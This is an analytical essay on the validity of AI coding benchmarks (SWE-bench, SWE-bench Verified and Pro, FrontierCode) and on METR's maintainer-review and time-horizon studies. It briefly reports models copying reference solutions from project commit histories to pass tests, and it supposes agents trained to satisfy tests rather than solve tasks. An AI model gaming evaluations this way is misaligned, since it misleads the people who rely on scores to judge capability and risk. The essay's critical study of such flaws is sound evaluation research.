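Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that its maintainers merge or turn down. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change, and dropped pull requests for which no test went from failing to passing or that caused installation or runtime errors. That left 2,294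 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

In each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the code from before the human fix, but never sees the tests. Its patch must pass the "fail-to-pass" tests, which failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. It must also pass the "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed both before and after that fix and are used to check whether the patch has broken something else. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved.

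The average issue is 195 words long, and the average code base has 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changes about 33. A median of 51 tests per task check that existing behaviour still works. But 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so the agent's credit for fixing the reported problem depends on that one test.

Jimenez and colleagues present the SWE-bench tasks as real-world software engineering and say that models are free to produce solutions that differ from the human one, but the tests don't always allow this. A programmer who has just written a fix writes a test to confirm that it works, and has no reason to consider other solutions. Such a test can reject a correct patch that works differently, and it can accept a wrong patch whose mistake the original programmer would not have made. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and with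 scores that low it was hard to tell whether failures came from faulty tests or weak models.

### The Verified subset

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. For this, 93 Python developers examined 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped every task that got a 2 or a 3 from any of the three.

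One of the bad tasks came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. In the issue, a user pointed out that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they were missing something. The test required a two-sentence deprecation warning, worded exactly as contributors had agreed in a discussion that the agent can't see.

The developers found severe problems with the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and with the issue text in 38.3%. Altogether, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's solve rate rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but solve rates also rose within each band of difficulty, as would be expected if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

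The developers had no rating scale for tests that accept wrong solutions, only a free-text field for other major problems. "Verified" therefore meant that three people had found no serious unfairness to the agent, not that a passing patch was correct.

### The audit of February 2026

Many of the tasks that models still failed turned out to be unfair to the agent. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks.

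In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the human fix. One task is to make a diagram tool show Python type hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a program that draws the diagram correctly but calls the function something else fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that wasn't described in the issue. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate problems. The task description included only one of them, but the tests checked all three. A further 5.1% of tasks had other flaws.

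OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. The rate for the whole set is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited tasks that models had failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. The other 362 tasks may contain more such tests, for instance where o3 passed because it remembered the fix, so 82 is a minimum. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study of maintainers' verdicts, assumes that the tests reject no patch a maintainer would merge, and the audit casts doubt on that too.

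All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 review, in which three developers found no serious problems. To notice that a test is too strict, a reviewer has to think of a correct solution that the test would reject, which is difficult with only the human fix to look at. Thousands of failed attempts by AI agents make such solutions much easier to find.

### Scores above the ceiling

If an agent can't solve the 82 flawed tasks from the information it receives, it can legitimately solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. An agent that scored 90% would have solved 450 tasks, at least 32 of them flawed. It might guess a function name once or twice, perhaps from the project's naming conventions, but it would almost certainly need information from outside the task to match dozens of unstated requirements. That information would most likely come from contaminated training data.

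The ceiling isn't exact, because OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" and some may be only difficult. A score below the ceiling also doesn't rule out that a model learned some of the fixes in training. The best score OpenAI cited in February 2026 was 80.9%, yet its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these tasks involves the web framework Django. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

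OpenAI then looked for contamination directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns about each task to draw out details they could only have memorised. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so when the prompt contained little more than the task's ID number. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

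These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published no estimate of how many, or how many points memory added to a score. Its evidence therefore does not fully support its conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark. The best score had risen by 6 points, or 30 tasks, in six months, and nobody has shown how many of those tasks the models remembered.

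Jimenez and colleagues had already checked for contamination in 2023 by comparing how models did on tasks from before that year and on later ones. Most models did about equally well on both, with GPT-4 as the exception. But the models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so the check could hardly have revealed a modest advantage on the older ones.

When a benchmark contains flawed tasks, contamination distorts rankings most among the strongest agents. Two strong agents may both solve nearly all of the sound tasks, so the difference in their scores comes mainly from the flawed ones, where an agent that remembers the original fixes has an advantage. That advantage introduces construct-irrelevant variance, which accounts for a larger share of the score differences between agents as they get better at engineering.

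### The successor and its withdrawal

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs, which made the benchmark, says it has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and the reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. Where an issue was vague, experts added the missing requirements rather than discarding the task. OpenAI had also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but less of it, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

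In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that roughly 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). An independent review, in which five engineers checked each flagged task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). Because the engineers saw only flagged tasks, we can't tell how often they would have called an unflagged task broken.

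A simple ceiling of 70% would be too low here, because "broken" includes tasks with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass, and those tasks raise scores. If we set them aside, the ceiling is higher:

| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, mainly weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Tasks an agent may be unable to solve fairly | about 170 | about 180 |
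| Implied ceiling | 76.7% | 75.4% |

A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, 26 to 36 more than the two ceilings allow. Models may have passed the extra tasks by remembering solutions or by copying them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Some tasks may also be less broken than the reviewers thought.

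OpenAI carried out both audits and sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it might find it convenient to blame the test when its progress slows. However, it reported contamination in its own model and withdrew its recommendation of a benchmark on which scores were rising fast. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides an informal outside check on the second audit. It covers the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The top of that range is close to the 23–25% that OpenAI's figures give once we leave out the weak tests.

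### Patches that pass but are wrong

Tests that are too weak let wrong patches pass, so an audit of tasks that models fail will rarely find them. Other researchers have looked for them among the tasks that models pass. The simplest method is to run more of a project's existing tests, since SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the developers' tests on the passing patches of three tools. On average, 7.8% of these patches broke something that the human fix left intact, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

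In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write new tests. Their program first targeted the lines of code that the human fix affects. It then generated wrong versions of the fix that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Scores dropped by a similar amount on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so its tests were no better even though its tasks were harder.

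Tests written this way can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected their own tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks enforced details of the human fix, the same fault OpenAI had found in the original tests. They corrected these tests before reporting the figures above.

Whether a test is too weak can also depend on how one reads the task. One issue is a request for Django's PostgreSQL client to pass the database password in a new way. The human fix converts the password to text first, but 25 patches from AI agents don't, so they fail if the configured password is a number. Yu and colleagues call these patches wrong. A critic could answer that the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a test for them is too wide in OpenAI's sense. A careful engineer would probably add the conversion, but people will disagree about whether a patch without it solves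 the issue. This partly explains why estimates of wrongly accepted patches vary so much. An earlier set of generated tests, from *UTBoost* (2025), rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches.

### What the tasks cover

A benchmark with perfect tests could still be a poor sample of software engineering. Jimenez and colleagues used only pull requests with tests, which excludes work that programmers rarely test, such as choosing an architecture or writing documentation. The selection for SWE-bench Verified narrowed the range further by favouring clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, according to Epoch AI. All 500 tasks are in Python, more than 40% come from Django, and none involves building a web application, as Raykar (2025) points out. Epoch AI also reports that experienced engineers could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. The 2024 annotators estimated that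 196 tasks would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

A score on these tasks supports a claim about small, well-described repairs to Python libraries. Whether it supports a broader claim depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, and the people who build benchmarks often don't say. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined the nine coding benchmarks that appear in the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. SWE-bench Verified is no longer among them, but Anthropic still reported a result on SWE-bench Pro. For eight of the nine, Berndt and colleagues could identify a construct and a metric:

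| Benchmark | Tasks | Construct | Stated or inferred | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | Software engineering | Stated | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Software engineering | Stated | Pass rate |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 | Software engineering | Inferred | Pass rate, rubrics |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | Software development | Inferred | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | 150 | Coding | Inferred | Pass rate, rubric score |
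| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | Bug fixing | Inferred | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 | Use of the command line | Inferred | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | Web development | Inferred | Share of workflows that succeed |

Only two of the eight benchmarks come with a statement of what they measure. For the other six, Berndt and colleagues inferred this from the tasks. Seven use a pass rate as a main result, and FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas add rubrics for qualities such as maintainability. The ninth benchmark, FrontierSWE, has 34 tasks, and its introductory blog post had too little detail to classify it.

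Data about the tasks would at least let users see where an agent succeeds. Berndt and colleagues examined these data for seven benchmarks. Six name each task's source repository, four name the programming language, and only two record difficulty. Terminal-Bench gives an estimate of how long an expert would need, while SWE-bench Pro only marks some tasks as hard. If one agent beats another on any of the other five, users can't tell from the published task data whether it did so on the easy tasks or the hard ones.

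The study is preliminary and doesn't establish that any of these benchmarks is invalid. One researcher extracted the constructs with help from a language model, and another reader might have chosen different labels. Berndt and colleagues did not systematically check how the makers had validated their tests, and they point out that makers may have done validation work they didn't describe. They also did no factor analysis, so it is unknown whether DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual measure the same ability when both claim to measure "software engineering".

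Benchmark makers in other fields seem more willing to define their subject. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something researchers disagree about. About half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The reviewers had to make many judgment calls, and when two of them read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

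The figures of 78.2% and two out of eight do not show that builders of coding benchmarks are unusually careless, because eight is a small sample and the two studies may have counted different things as a definition. These builders may also feel less need to define their construct, because a bug from a real project looks like software engineering to anyone. Psychologists call this face validity, and it is little help in judging what the collection leaves out.

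*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on single tasks. Its checklist has two central conditions. Outcome validity requires that the grader pass the agent's work if and only if the agent has succeeded at the task. The tests for `get_annotation` violate this condition by rejecting correct work, and weak tests violate it by accepting wrong work. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being measured, and a memorised fix violates that. In Kane's terms, outcome validity is the scoring inference, while task validity concerns what can be inferred about the agent from a correct score.

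Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found each kind of flaw in seven. The clearest example is τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct response is to leave the booking unchanged, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

Some benchmark builders have begun to report how their benchmarks measure up to the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does this for a benchmark of scientific machine-learning tasks and lists the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. The checklist makes such omissions visible, although in this case the builders assessed their own benchmark. The two central conditions also apply to each task separately, so a benchmark could meet both on every task even if all its tasks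 were one-hour repairs to Django.

### When a flawed test still ranks models

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that most people use them to compare models, and that a test with errors may still put models in the right order. Suppose that an agent writes correct patches for a share *q* of the tasks, that the tests reject a correct patch with probability *a*, and that they accept a wrong one with probability *b*. Its expected score is

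*s* = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b* = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q*.

If *a* and *b* are the same for all agents and add up to less than 1, a higher *q* always gives a higher expected score. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, agents that truly solve 60% and 70% of the tasks have expected scores of 62% and 69%. The agents stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7.

The order can change when the error rates differ between agents. If the weaker agent's wrong patches pass with probability 0.4, perhaps because its developers trained it to satisfy tests, it scores 70% and ranks above the stronger agent. Contamination has a similar effect, because the tests reject fewer correct patches from an agent that remembers the names in the human fix.

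Yu and colleagues' results suggest that error rates differ between agents. Their tests rejected about 21% of the passing patches from the first-place agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, and about 16% of those from the second-place agent, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. With those patches rejected, TRAE fell to fifth place and live-SWE-agent rose to first. The difference in rejection rates is only about two standard errors, so chance may have contributed.

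Across the 30 best agents, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. With the milder *UTBoost* tests, the correlation was 0.98. These agents' scores lie close together, so small corrections easily reorder them. The original top five spanned only 2.4 points, or 12 tasks. The ranking is much more reliable over a wider range of scores. No plausible correction of the tests would put GPT-4o, at 33.2%, ahead of an agent at 78.8%.

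A buyer can trust a large difference between two agents' scores, at least for tasks like those in the benchmark, provided neither agent has had much more exposure to those tasks than the other. A difference of a point or two near the top means very little. A ranking is also not enough when a decision depends on whether a score reaches a threshold. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of its evaluations for the "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models, and knowing which model is best doesn't show whether any of them has reached that level.

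## Maintainers review AI patches that passed the tests

A regulator who compares a score with a threshold needs to know what the score means outside the benchmark. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of SWE-bench Verified, for example, the regulator needs to know whether the people responsible for the code would accept its work on 60% of those issues. Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR tested this in March 2026, using maintainers' decisions as the criterion, and found that maintainers would merge far fewer patches than pass the tests.

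### How the maintainers judged the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. According to METR's counts for each model, 265 patches had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and were included as a check.

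The maintainers reviewed patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects from the time of each issue. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any request. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR told them that some patches were written by people, but not which ones. METR concedes that this blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a patch from years ago or recognise the style of an AI model.

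Maintainers often saw several patches for the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient over time. METR found no sign of this. Each later round of review changed the chance of acceptance by 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.7.

Some conditions favoured the agents. METR deleted leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers not to penalise missing tests. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the software that runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. To make up for this, METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them more trusting.

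### The gap between tests and maintainers

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. On that basis, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.2). After METR adjusted for how strictly the maintainers judged human patches, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that passed.

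Finishing touches explain only part of the gap. METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as a success if its reviewer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that bar, but the agents' scores were still about half of their automated scores.

The size of the gap varied a lot between projects:

| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap, in points (standard error) | Yearly growth of the gap, in points (standard error) |
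|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether pytest has high standards or that maintainer is strict. METR's standard errors reflect only the variation between patches, so they don't measure how much the result would change with other maintainers or projects. The mean gap across the three projects is 28 points. If we treat them as a random sample of open-source projects, the standard error is about 7.6 points, and with only three projects a 95% interval would include zero. All three gaps are large and in the same direction, so a gap probably exists in other projects too, but its size could be quite different.

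The patches were also small. The human fixes in METR's sample change about 17 lines on average. METR had earlier reviewed an agent's work on 18 larger tasks, where the human changes averaged over 500 lines. However, its own staff did that review, and the two results aren't strictly comparable.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main groups: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

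These objections point to different flaws in the benchmark. If a patch passes the tests without solving the reported problem, the scoring is wrong even for someone who cares only about working code. The tests were never meant to check whether a patch follows the project's conventions, so a working patch that ignores them can still pass. This is construct underrepresentation, and adding more tests of the program's behaviour wouldn't fix it.

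Both kinds of objection were common, and their mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. The merge rate hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, although many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

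GPT-5's result matters for the argument that a flawed test can still rank models correctly. METR converted both sets of results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
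| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' reviews. The horizons are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. Still, one would expect a change in rank like this if the tests wrongly accept more patches from some models than from others.

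### Whether the gap is growing

If models were learning to pass tests faster than they were learning to write acceptable code, benchmark scores would exaggerate their rate of progress as well as their current ability. METR found that the adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the automated score, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

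The estimate also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink. With only five models, the maintainers' verdicts could equally show a single improvement in late 2024 followed by little change. METR calls the evidence on the trend weak.

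Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, is fairly optimistic, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, because models would soon make up even a tenfold shortfall if AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 8 minutes would take about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months, to reach 50 minutes. But this estimate assumes that the horizon measured by maintainers doubles as quickly as the one measured by tests, and METR's data are too noisy to show whether it does.

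### How reliable are the maintainers?

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. On average they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate to expect from these reviewers and divides each model's rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%.

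Psychologists make a similar correction, called the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. Suppose an aptitude test correlates 0.40 with supervisors' ratings of employees, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.64. Random error in the ratings weakens the correlation, so psychologists divide the correlation by the square root of the reliability. The result, 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, estimates the test's correlation with ratings free of random error.

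METR corrects a proportion instead of a correlation. A reviewer can misjudge a good patch only by rejecting it, so these errors don't cancel out the way random stopwatch errors do over many runs. If most of the patches are good, mistaken rejections lower the acceptance rate however many patches reviewers see. Mistakenly accepting bad patches raises the rate, and METR's division doesn't account for that.

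Let *q* be the true share of mergeable patches among those reviewed, and *f* the share of bad patches that reviewers accept. If reviewers accept 68% of good patches, the observed acceptance rate is

*m* = 0.68*q* + *f*(1 − *q*),

which gives

*q* = (*m* − *f*)/(0.68 − *f*).

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that *f* is zero, meaning that reviewers never accept a bad patch. The table shows how much the answer depends on that assumption, first for METR's example of 34% and then for the study's test-passing patches, of which maintainers accepted about 39.5%.

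| Bad patches accepted (*f*) | True share if reviewers accept 34% | True share if reviewers accept 39.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 58% |
| 10% | 41% | 51% |
| 20% | 29% | 41% |

The average gap between tests and maintainers would be about 28 points instead of 24 if the maintainers accepted a tenth of the bad patches, and about 34 if they accepted a fifth. METR could have estimated this share, *f*, by slipping in some patches with known faults.

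The division also assumes that all 47 human patches deserved acceptance. Project standards change, so some of the patches may not meet today's. If only 90% of them were good, and reviewers never accepted a bad one, reviewers would accept about 76% of good patches, and the true rate for the model in METR's example would be 45%. On the other hand, maintainers may have recognised some human patches and approved them more readily. If they accept only 60% of unfamiliar good patches, the true rate is 57%.

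The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that interval and about 30 points at the high end.

This kind of correction also can't fix a criterion that is consistently wrong. If all four maintainers disliked a style of code that most projects accept, dividing by 0.68 would not remove that bias. METR could have better separated random from consistent strictness by asking two maintainers to review the same patches and measuring their agreement. Scikit-learn had two maintainers, but METR divided the patches between them.

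### Good patches that fail the tests

The maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, to check the assumption that none was mergeable. Only one issue had a valid patch that the tests had rejected. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, in which over half of the tasks had tests that were too strict or too wide.

Most of the difference comes from how each group chose its sample. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. This removes most tasks that a model fails through an occasional mistake, and leaves a high proportion with faulty tests. METR's failed patches came from a pilot and a later check, were not randomly selected, and would include many ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's engineers also judged whether a task could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether one particular patch was good. These judgments can differ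 because a task with an unfair test can still receive a bad patch.

A rough calculation shows that both findings could be right. OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. METR's five models failed about 42% of their tasks, so even if they failed every flawed task, those would account for only about two fifths of the failures. If a quarter of those patches were otherwise acceptable, maintainers would approve about 10% of all failed patches, or two or three in a sample of 27 on average. They would approve one or none in about a quarter of such samples.

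METR repeated its analysis with the observed error rate of 1 in 27 and got similar results. But a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. At that rate, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12, so its size depends more on the assumption about failed patches than METR's check suggests.

### One attempt and no feedback

The agents had one attempt at each task and never saw the maintainers' comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after review, and the study used the final versions of their patches. METR therefore doesn't claim the models couldn't write mergeable code, and thinks better instructions might remove many of the quality problems. A request for changes is also milder than a rejection, since a maintainer who asks for a variable to be renamed will probably merge the patch the next day.

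As a next step, METR suggests letting agents respond to review comments and measuring how long it takes to reach an acceptable patch. Such a study would be closer to ordinary work and would show more about how useful agents are to developers. In early 2025, METR had found that developers worked more slowly with AI.

METR studied one harness and part of one benchmark, and the newest model it tested dates from September 2025. No one appears to have published a replication with models from 2026. The finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing patches therefore comes from older models, and may not hold for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

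### Real merge decisions as a criterion

Agents now submit pull requests to many public projects, and researchers can count how many the projects merge. These are real decisions and far more numerous than METR's, but many involve little scrutiny. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review at all, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. For changes meant to speed up programs, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports merge rates of 57% for agents and 65% for people. But the median time to merge for agents' merged changes was 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, which is too little time for most people to review a change properly. The median for people's changes was 2.65 hours.

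Projects also leave pull requests unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests with fixes by agents and found that failing tests and incomplete fixes were common among the unmerged ones, but so were workflow and timing problems. A merge rate from GitHub can therefore overstate or understate the quality of the patches. METR's blinded reviews are far fewer but more informative about each patch.

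Data on merged patches suggest that *f* is above zero in practice. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports on 30 merged fixes for performance problems, of which nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The share of merged patches that are bad depends on how many bad ones the agents submitted as well as on *f*, so *f* isn't necessarily 30%. Suppose that agents submit 50 good and 50 bad patches and that maintainers accept 34 of the good ones, or 68%. For 30% of the merged patches to be bad, *f* would have to be about 29%. If the agents submitted fewer bad patches, *f* would have to be higher. METR's paid reviewers were probably more careful than that, although they couldn't run the usual checks on the code.

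Researchers can also follow merged code over time, which gives evidence of predictive validity. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of work people give agents. Maintainers could hardly have picked out the pull requests that later needed a fix, because they looked almost the same as the others when they were merged. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure how long agents' code lasts and how much work it takes to maintain. That would be a better criterion for many purposes, but the results arrive months later, when newer models may have replaced those studied.

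### Benchmarks for mergeable code

Some benchmark builders have responded by grading patches against maintainers' standards. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as a reason for creating it. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed the faults that would make them refuse to merge a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. Other patches receive a weighted score that also covers qualities such as readability.

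One task was to add a function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so no test of its current behaviour could detect the fault. The maintainer rejected the patch partly because of this, since a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Another maintainer might let such a fault through with a comment.

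The best models still score below 50% on the newer version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7, in third place, 28.6%. These figures are average scores, not merge rates. Because a patch with a disqualifying fault scores zero and no patch can score more than 100%, a model that averages 45.5% must have avoided all the disqualifying faults in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more.

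Cognition also reports that in 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, often because reviewers had found subtle mistakes in the original. This supports the idea that METR's maintainers were sometimes right to reject human patches their projects had accepted.

Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any patch that meets FrontierCode's criteria, and that the benchmark misjudges patches 81% less often than other leading benchmarks. Both claims come from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and its announcement doesn't compare the scores with new decisions by maintainers. Standards written down in advance may not predict what maintainers will decide about a patch they have never seen. Cognition could check whether they do by repeating METR's experiment on FrontierCode, with maintainers who had no part in writing the criteria.

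## METR's time horizon: human working time as a unit of AI capability

METR expressed the maintainers' verdicts as 50% time horizons, the human working time of tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure because AI models soon outgrow any single benchmark, which makes it hard to compare models released several years apart. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes.

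### How METR computes a horizon

The current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, which METR sorts into 79 families of similar tasks. Most of them (157) come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Another 66 are single steps that take a developer less than a minute, and five are machine-learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues give these examples from the original version:

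| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from a list of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data files, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors | 8 hours |

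To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to attempt it, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four is rated at two hours. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

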